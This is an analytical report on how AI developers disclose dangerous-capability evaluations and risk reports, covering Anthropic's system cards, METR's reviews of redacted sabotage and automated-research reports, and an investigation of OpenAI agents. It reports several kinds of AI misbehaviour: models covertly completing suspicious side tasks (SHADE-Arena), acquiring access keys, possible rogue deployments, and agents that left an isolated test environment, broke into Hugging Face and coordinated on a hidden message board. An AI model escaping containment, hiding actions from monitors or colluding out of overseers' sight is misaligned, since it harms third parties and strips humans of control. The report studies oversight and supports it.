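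The July and September cards also define "high concern" differently for a test of whether a model can design genetic material that gets past the safety screening at DNA companies. In July, a model reached that level if it got past every screening method for at least one of ten disease agents. In September, it had to meet every criterion for all ten agents on every method, which is much harder. The September card does not mention the difference, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold or corrected an earlier description. The difference matters little because Anthropic doubts that the test predicts real success and plans to drop it.

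### Where the conclusion rests on judgment

Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and some of the Forum's experts wanted more openness for such claims of inability. Anthropic bases the claim mainly on reports from people who worked with the model. Reviewers praised its high-level planning and its grasp of the literature, and rated the scenarios they had developed with it as largely feasible. They also found that it presented guesses as figures, made errors of scale and offered few new ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

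Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights that only a few world-leading experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. With so few chemists, readers can't tell whether the model is good at chemistry and one expert used it badly, or it is bad at chemistry and two experts used it well.

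The planning exercise tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist training. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their disadvantage, but the exercise was too small to establish this. There are ten ways to pick two teams out of five, so even if the specialists had taken the top two places, the chance of that happening by luck would have been one in ten. No team worked without the model, so the only evidence of how much it helped is that seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without it.

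Even so, the card gave outsiders enough to form a view. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objected that the conclusion relied too heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other dangers. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, the firm that had worked on the planning exercise.

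In the July card for Opus 5, part of the comparison with Mythos 5 rests on three runs of one test. Anthropic held no expert sessions for Opus 5 because it did not expect the model to be more capable than Mythos 5. Opus 5 then matched or beat Mythos 5 on much of the automated testing, and it passed the first line for concern on the RNA test. Anthropic still judged it the weaker model, partly because of a harmless protein-design project that each model had 24 hours to complete. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 designs in one run and none in another. If the models were equally capable and exactly one of the three runs was going to produce all 30 designs, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be Mythos 5's.

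Anthropic acknowledged that it had not done these experiments at scale, and it had other reasons for its view. But because it described them, readers could dispute the conclusion. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asked why Fable 5, a sister model of Mythos 5, needed strict biology filters if Opus 5 did not.

Anthropic defines the CB-2 threshold in words, so no score settles whether a model has reached it. The company revised the threshold in 2026 and recorded the change in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. A verbal threshold leaves a company more room to decide after testing what counts as crossing it, though it may have good reasons to revise a definition as it learns more. Anthropic could limit this discretion by stating before the sessions what pattern of expert ratings would change its conclusion.

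OpenAI's cards are shorter than Anthropic's, and the same blogger, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the 2026 card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" by comparison. But a short card that gave the number of attempts and the human baseline would be more useful than a long one that didn't. Unlike Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 also had a published outside report, from SecureBio, which tested the model before release. Readers could therefore compare OpenAI's account of the biological risks with an outside one.

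### What zero failures can prove

Developers often report that testers saw no dangerous result. What this is worth depends on the number of attempts. Let p be the chance of a dangerous result on any one attempt. The chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

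If testers observe no failures in 30 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, so a model that fails nearly one time in ten could still pass. With 3,000 attempts, the bound is 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a close approximation. Readers who know only that testers observed no failures can't calculate the bound, so they can't put any limit on the failure rate.

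Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that no expert had yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. For the three chemists, the formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of suitable chemists who would give the top mark. So even if Anthropic had picked the three at random, more than half of the rest might have given it. With nine experts, the limit would be 28%.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from August 2026. Anthropic had run about 133 million chats with contractors while the filters were off, and it had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check what the people in those chats had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers were trying to draw out harmful answers, and the other 62 came from neither.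 Staff read all 62, plus 30 picked at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Staff read all 62, so there is no sampling error there. If the other 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, as seems likely, up to about 34 of those 378 could still have been concerning. The bigger uncertainty is how many harmful chats Sonnet 5 failed to flag. To estimate that, staff would need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

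The formula also assumes that the tests resemble what an attacker would do. Attackers choose the approach most likely to work, and they can repeat it. If a safeguard fails once in a thousand tries, someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Developers can reduce that chance by banning users who keep trying, so a card that gave both the failure rate and how quickly such users are detected would be much more informative than a card that gave only one of them.

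### Low scores and weak elicitation

A model may also score badly because the testers failed to elicit its full ability. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability always scores low. If elicitation is so good that a capable model would score low only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the chance that the model is capable from 50% to about 5%. If elicitation is poor and a capable model would score low 60% of the time, a low score reduces that chance only to about 38%.

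The LessWrong reviewers questioned whether the RNA test, in which a participant studies measurements of some genetic sequences and then designs better ones, gave Mythos 5.1 enough resources to show its full ability. People had up to three hours, while the model had two hours and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. Based on what skilled scientists earn, they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Cost is a rough measure because a model works much faster than a person. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic give the model larger budgets and publish how its score changes. If the score levels off, more effort would probably not have revealed much more ability.

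In July, Anthropic ran a second version of the test that gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. That version has no human comparison, because the human participants never saw earlier attempts.

The reviewers could make their criticism only because Anthropic had published the budgets. Under the Forum's tiers, details of elicitation normally go to trusted networks. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted these details to be public, but there was not enough agreement. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent or the general kind of tools used. That would help readers a good deal at little risk, although they could not tell from the hours alone whether testers spent the time well.

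### Grading what developers disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns these concerns into a checklist. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers a test's relevance to a real threat, how it was built and scored, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and people performed, and how the developer interpreted the results.

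*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others left out, but all three were weak on sample questions and full lists of elicitation conditions. These were among the most detailed reports available, so the comparison probably makes the industry look better than it is. It also suggests that much of the missing detail is not hazardous, since a rival had often published the same kind of information.

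The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has a much wider scope. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on users. The average fell from 58 the year before to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum came in the middle. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall does not measure how much less any one developer disclosed. A company could also earn most of its points for disclosures unrelated to weapons tests.

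Audit Cards, which Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, would add context that a score leaves out by recording who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports they looked at omitted details such as conflicts of interest and the level of access. An Audit Card for the Mythos 5.1 planning exercise would include who paid for the exercise and who chose the graders.

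Evaluation Cards would also ask about omitted runs. Anthropic partly answers this for Opus 5 by explaining that it reports the highest score from any version. This is the cautious choice in a test for dangerous abilities, because it makes the model look more dangerous.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined what happens after an evaluator reports a problem. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and counted 1,120 findings in them. Of these, 211 were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a safety hazard by the developers' own standards; 179 of the 211 also met the study's test for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no public response from the company that was specific,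 proportionate and openly linked to the finding.

That figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because it includes developers that fixed a fault without disclosing the fix or without crediting the evaluator. Some companies have made fixes after confidential government tests. Outsiders can't tell undisclosed fixes from neglected problems, but a company could settle the question with a sentence in its next system card.

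These studies all grade how well developers report their tests, not how safe the models are. A developer could score well by fully reporting a test that measures the wrong thing. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that many assessments do measure the wrong thing. They say developers use inadequate benchmarks and rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot get from text, as a barrier, so reassuring results may give a false sense of security. If they are right, publishing more about those tests would make the mistake easier to find but would not make the models safer. Conversely, a company with excellent tests would score poorly if it disclosed little about them.

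### Details that help attackers

Much of what is missing, such as the number of attempts, would be of little help to attackers, though developers can fairly object that other details would help attackers as well as critics. Developers can also describe a test's method without revealing its content. For the RNA test, Anthropic published the time limits, the number of participants and the scoring, while Dyno's sequences stayed private. The Forum similarly suggests publishing a sample question with the name of the virus removed.

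In other cases the method itself is dangerous to publish, as with successful jailbreak prompts. A precise list of the steps at which a model gave bad advice would help readers judge a claim that the model lacks a capability, but an attacker could also use it to see which advice to check elsewhere. Even naming a model can be hazardous if a report shows that the model has both dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards. In that case the Forum would withhold the name, unless the model is already public and outside security experts could help fix the problem.

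Developers also withhold material for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted account of the company's protections against biological weapons, lists three kinds of sensitive content that only the internal version covers in full: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analysis.

### SecureBio's review

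When an evaluation's method can't be published without its dangerous content, outside experts can review the evidence for the public. SecureBio has published a pilot review of this kind, covering an Anthropic risk report. The LessWrong reviewers cite it as a description of how an assessor could see all the non-public data behind a risk judgment, ask follow-up questions, and then publish its own conclusion. Readers still don't see the dangerous material, but they learn whether biologists outside the company found the argument convincing.

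When SecureBio tests models itself, it asks for versions without safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model knows. It keeps a held-out set of questions to check for contamination, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. It gives developers only summary results, so that they can't train for particular tasks. It also promises to tell readers if redactions materially affect its conclusions.

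Few people are qualified to do such a review, which limits how independent it can be. SecureBio staff helped to write the STREAM standard, and the organisation created or helped to create several of the tests in Anthropic's cards. It may therefore be slower than an outside reviewer to notice flaws in those tests. SecureBio discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, which helps readers allow for this but doesn't give them a second opinion.

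Anthropic publishes a system card with each model but releases its risk reports on a separate schedule. The August 2026 report covered its models as of 15 July, so even a thorough review of that report would have left out Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. The LessWrong reviewers want an outside assessment of this kind for every major release.

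## Redacted risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic has let METR read some of its risk reports in full and ask questions about them. Anthropic then publishes each report, which may have passages removed, and METR publishes a review. The review includes METR's opinion on whether the redactions are justified, which gives outsiders an assessment from people who have read the missing passages.

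### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic and METR first tried this with a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting its successors' training data. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on severe risks. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and METR agreed that it was very low.

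On 20 August, Anthropic sent a small METR team its draft, the passages it planned to remove, and the replacement text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked the team to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential. Anthropic removed fairly little. The missing text concerned how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and where its internal research stands. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each removal where it occurred, so readers did not have to wonder whether the unmarked pages had gaps too.

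Two of the missing details affected METR's own assessment: how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" between models. Effective compute is the computing power that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material, and readers of the published report now learn that METR received an estimate, but not what it was. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figure, but could not verify it directly. Readers therefore know that METR took the figure into account, but both they and METR have to trust Anthropic for it.

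METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR published the questions but not the answers. To check the answers, it got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. Before publishing, it interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on ten answers about different aspects of a model's training and behaviour.

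Part of one answer became public because Anthropic had to correct it. METR had asked about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction is good evidence that a reviewer with access can improve a risk report, since an outsider would probably not have known to ask. It is also a reason for some caution about the other nine answers.

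An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were left out. METR explains that Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its report and dealt with others in conversation or in writing, but readers of the review can't tell which problems were fixed in the report.

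### The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR's second review of this kind covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) judged the redactions by the four criteria METR had used in the pilot.

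| Criterion | METR's question | METR's answer for the Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much is missing, and what kind of material is it? | Five passages, each with a footnote: four labelled "intellectual property protection" and one labelled "public safety reasons" |
| Justification | Does METR agree with the stated reasons? | Broadly yes, with reservations about two labels |
| Balance | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in openness? | Yes for all five, though part of one passage could be public at little cost |
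| Materiality | Does the missing text bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained no intellectual property. METR did not object, because the passage was commercially sensitive, but the difference matters to readers who see only the label. "Intellectual property" suggests a technique that a rival could copy. Commercially sensitive information could also be a sales forecast, or a fact that would put customers off, which a company has more reason to hide from the public as well as from rivals. METR had seen the passage and accepted the redaction, so the passage presumably contained nothing alarming.

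METR would have preferred the last label to read "public safety and operational security reasons", which suggests that the passage would have helped someone get around Anthropic's defences. A reader who saw only "public safety" might have imagined something different, such as instructions for a weapon.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, except for some information in one passage, which it thought could be made public with little downside. METR didn't identify the passage, and perhaps couldn't have done so without hinting at its contents. Outsiders who want to press Anthropic to publish the information therefore don't know which of the five footnotes to ask about.

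### What the footnotes did not cover

The footnotes mark text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not information that was never in the report. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic's private answers affected the review more visibly than the redacted passages did. METR did not assess whether each of those answers should have been public.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models. METR objected that the company had not looked far enough into the cause, but withdrew the objection after some of Anthropic's answers addressed it. Readers know that METR found the explanation good enough, but they don't know what it was.

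In another case, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan the tasks it trained Opus 4.6 on for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR thought the report gave too little information about this scan. It first rated the problem as significant, then lowered the rating to minor after Anthropic privately supplied more results and described how people had reviewed them. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which readers know only because METR mentioned it, and that a basic human check had found those tasks no more worrying than the rest.

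SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models and called the result concerning. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect unnoticed faults in the report's other experiments.

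The fault made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it probably was, so Anthropic had no obvious reputational reason to conceal it. But a reader with only Anthropic's documents would have trusted the score. METR's review warns about the score without giving a corrected one or explaining what went wrong.

Not all of the private information was reassuring. Anthropic gave METR more details about the model's tendency to acquire access keys, and said that this behaviour had no clear source. It also described how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. Partly for this reason, METR doubted that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was strong evidence of how Opus 4.6 would behave. When Anthropic checked the review for confidential material, METR reworded this criticism to reveal less about the differences. That was the only change, and METR says that none of its major conclusions depended on the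 missing detail.

Readers learn more from a redaction than from an omission. If a company puts an awkward test result in its draft and then redacts it, the public version has a footnote giving the reason, METR gives an opinion on the redaction, and readers know where to direct their questions. If the company leaves the result out of the draft and tells METR about it only when asked, there is no footnote, and METR gives no opinion on whether the result should be public. If METR doesn't ask, it may never learn of the result. A company could therefore avoid criticism of its redactions by writing shorter drafts, though there is no sign that Anthropic left things out of its drafts for this reason.

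### Two versions of the review, and a veto

The March review was more open than the pilot in one respect, because METR published a review of each version of Anthropic's report and listed the two significant and six minor criticisms it had removed from the later review. METR also removed a point about a test whose results Anthropic didn't trust. METR had wanted the score as well as the warning. Anthropic first told METR privately that the score was low, then included enough information in the revised report for METR to drop the point.

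Readers can follow this kind of change much more easily than one that depends on private correspondence, because they can read a criticism in the first review and look for the answer in Anthropic's public report. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version, which gives METR's opinion of the report as first received. METR promised to publish an updated review if the public report differed from the March version in any way that mattered to METR's opinions.

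Besides removing sensitive details, Anthropic could also have vetoed the publication of either review. But it allowed METR to tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked why if an announced review had not appeared. METR attributed the veto to the process still being a pilot and hoped future reviews would not be subject to one. Anthropic has since agreed that METR staff who work inside the company may publish assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

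The review also gives some idea of how Anthropic used its veto. METR rated its agreement as "uncertain" on one of the report's main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests. It added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic let METR publish both statements, so it was evidently willing to accept criticism of that severity. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion, so it is unknown whether Anthropic would have accepted a review that rejected it.

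### A section with nothing to redact

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which was separate from the sabotage report, covered several dangers. METR reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or its less capable models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in this section. A reader who judged openness by the number of redactions would have thought this section more open than the sabotage report.

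But the argument depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists among this evidence the company's own tests of research ability, its internal checks for signs of faster progress, and a survey of its staff. Anthropic summarised some of the evidence in the report and gave METR further details in a private document. METR did not assess whether leaving the rest out was appropriate, although it had given an opinion on five passages missing from the sabotage report.

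The most important evidence was the survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In the report, Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It had already disclosed in the model's system card that three of the 16 had at first thought replacement was likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

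METR saw the survey itself and found problems that readers of the summary could not have detected. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Staff could read in the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on these employees, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

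One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated version of the review.

In its March review of the sabotage report, METR had written that all five people changed their answers to negative ones. By then it had received answers to more than two dozen questions about the report, but it repeated Anthropic's account of the survey. The error emerged only when METR examined the survey more closely. Access to private information helps reviewers who ask the right questions, but even careful reviewers have time to ask only a limited number.

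METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a risky field of research. Outsiders can check much of that evidence. But it took time to accumulate, and the same argument can't be made for a model that only the company's staff can use.

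### Four companies in one public report

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For this report, METR assessed the risks itself instead of commenting on a company's assessment. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

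METR studied the companies' internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and other private information, and wrote each company a private report. METR also wrote the public report, in which it could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. A week before it planned to publish, METR sent the companies a draft. It presented this as a notice and did not ask for approval, but it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

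The companies therefore had less control over METR's conclusions than Anthropic had in March. None of them could veto the public report, but each could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. A conclusion is harder to defend or check without the facts behind it.

METR also marked removals in the *Frontier Risk Report* differently from Anthropic, which had put a footnote at each gap in the Opus 4.6 report. METR instead stated at the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. By METR's own account, the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mark those removals.

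Readers of that report can't tell how many details are missing or where. METR assures them that the missing details would not have changed its conclusions, but a detail that hardly matters to the risk of rogue deployments might matter a good deal to someone using the report to study how companies supervise their staff.

There is a fair argument against marking every removal in a report on several companies. If METR had described a practice at three companies and marked a removal for the fourth, readers would have been tempted to guess what was missing. A marked removal in a report on one company reveals less, because readers can't compare it with other companies' answers. METR could still have given the total number of removals across all four companies, which would have shown readers how much was missing without singling out any company.

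### Leaving without public mention

Companies could leave the project silently until they approved the use of their private information. They received their private reports before then, so a company could have read METR's findings about itself and then left. The project was also not tied to any product release, so outsiders did not know when to expect a company's results.

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect on a reader. Suppose 25 of 100 companies have a serious problem that METR would find. Twenty companies join the project, including five with a serious problem. Three of those five leave after reading their private reports. One of the other 15 also leaves, for an unrelated reason such as a change of management.

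| Group | Companies | With a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Joined and left | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Absent from the public report (both groups above) | 84 | 23 (27%) |
| Stayed | 16 | 2 (13%) |

METR doesn't name the four companies that left, so readers can't tell them apart from the 80 that never joined. If it did, readers would have good reason to worry about those four. As it is, an absent company has a 27% chance of having a serious problem, against 25% for companies in general, so readers can infer almost nothing from a company's absence. The developer xAI, for example, is not in the report. It may have declined to take part, METR may never have asked it, or it may have joined and left. Its absence is not evidence that METR found a problem or that it found none.

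Silent exits can also make the companies that stay look more typical than they are. In the example, only 13% of those that stayed have a serious problem, about half the rate among all 20 that joined. Generalising from the published findings to the whole industry would therefore be too optimistic. The size of this effect in the real project is unknown, and it may be zero, since there is no evidence that any company left. The four companies that stayed did so even though METR's overall finding was unflattering.

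The option may still have been worth offering. Companies were being asked to hand over sensitive information in an untried process, and some might have refused if leaving would have caused a scandal. If only five of the 100 companies in the example had been willing to join without the option, readers would have had at most five companies' results instead of 16.

METR could have published the number of companies that started and the number that finished, without naming them. That would work well with 100 companies, but only a handful have models as advanced as those in the report. If a fifth company had dropped out, journalists would soon have guessed its name. Announcing the participants at the start would be fairer, because every company would take the same risk before anyone knew the results. Anthropic had accepted something similar for its own reports when it let METR speak publicly about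 the reviews while they were in progress.

### How good relations shaped METR's choices

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with AI companies influenced both the project's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims, set a fairly high bar for challenging a redaction, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

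METR is under pressure because a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, leaving METR with less to report on. A reader who commented on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models.

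That is probably true while reviews are voluntary, though a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims also loses something if a respected evaluator withdraws. METR's objections therefore deserve more weight than its silence. Because METR has a high bar for objecting, a redaction it criticises is probably a bad one, but if it raises no objection, the redaction may be reasonable or METR may have thought it not worth an argument.

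METR drew a similar lesson. It wants future assessments, whether its own or others', to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Public and private wording in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections, and its *Updates* (2026), a dated list of its publications, includes a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one of the section on automated research on 5 November. Readers therefore waited two months or more for a second opinion.

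METR read both the public version and a private version of the report's section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultant's website, compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

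The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.3. At that rate, a company does less than 16 months' work in a year, measured at its earlier pace, while at 1.97 it does nearly two years' work. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. It also said that Anthropic's redactions had limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

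METR had found that the passages missing from the Opus 4.6 report made little difference to a reader's understanding. Here the two versions differed more, and the difference concerned a consequential number. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a remark quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders relying on the August wording would have had little reason to suspect this.

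METR published its own assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic on the same day as its review of that section. It estimated that, as of October, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's admission that, because Anthropic had redacted so much of the evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. A German translation of the statement, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. METR added a table of important evidence that it could or could not discuss.

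Readers learn more about the gaps from such a table than from METR's general statement in May, but they still can't see the evidence. This matters most where METR was unsure. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Thezvi noted that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so outside experts, who might have read the same evidence differently, couldn't examine it.

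Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff that the company was still weighing.

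The argument is strong for the methods that make research faster, since a rival could copy them, but weaker for the speed itself. A rival told that Anthropic's estimate was 1.97, rather than only that it was below two, would learn nothing about how to match it. A detailed breakdown of that figure might reveal more, because it could show which parts of the work AI had sped up most. But Anthropic could have published the central estimate and its doubts about that estimate in August while keeping the breakdown private.

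## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports dealt with potential harm. In August 2026, it reported on harm that had already happened, this time at OpenAI, which also decided what the investigators could see and publish.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) got out of the isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its agents were responsible, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

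### Seven questions and a two-day visit

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were assessing how the models had behaved, and that their work would inform its own technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the assessment and published it on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

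The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, the order of events, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the attack.

METR had just published its own list of what such an investigation should cover, which according to The Decoder included whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The agreement with OpenAI left out the causes in training, the remedies, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although agents had misused OpenAI's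 systems since May and broke further into them after 13 July. Outsiders therefore can't take METR's silence about events outside those dates as reassurance.

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but they spent six days there over three visits. They worked mainly from transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had a copy of an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to be isolated had left each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

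| Visit | Transcripts available | What else the investigators gained |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Interviews with about eight researchers, and the full message board late on the final day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Time to study the board and ask how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Information with which to check that the set was nearly complete |

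### How the investigators found the gap

OpenAI had collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators doubted that the set was complete, and on 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They also offered to continue with what they had, as long as their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything they had asked for.

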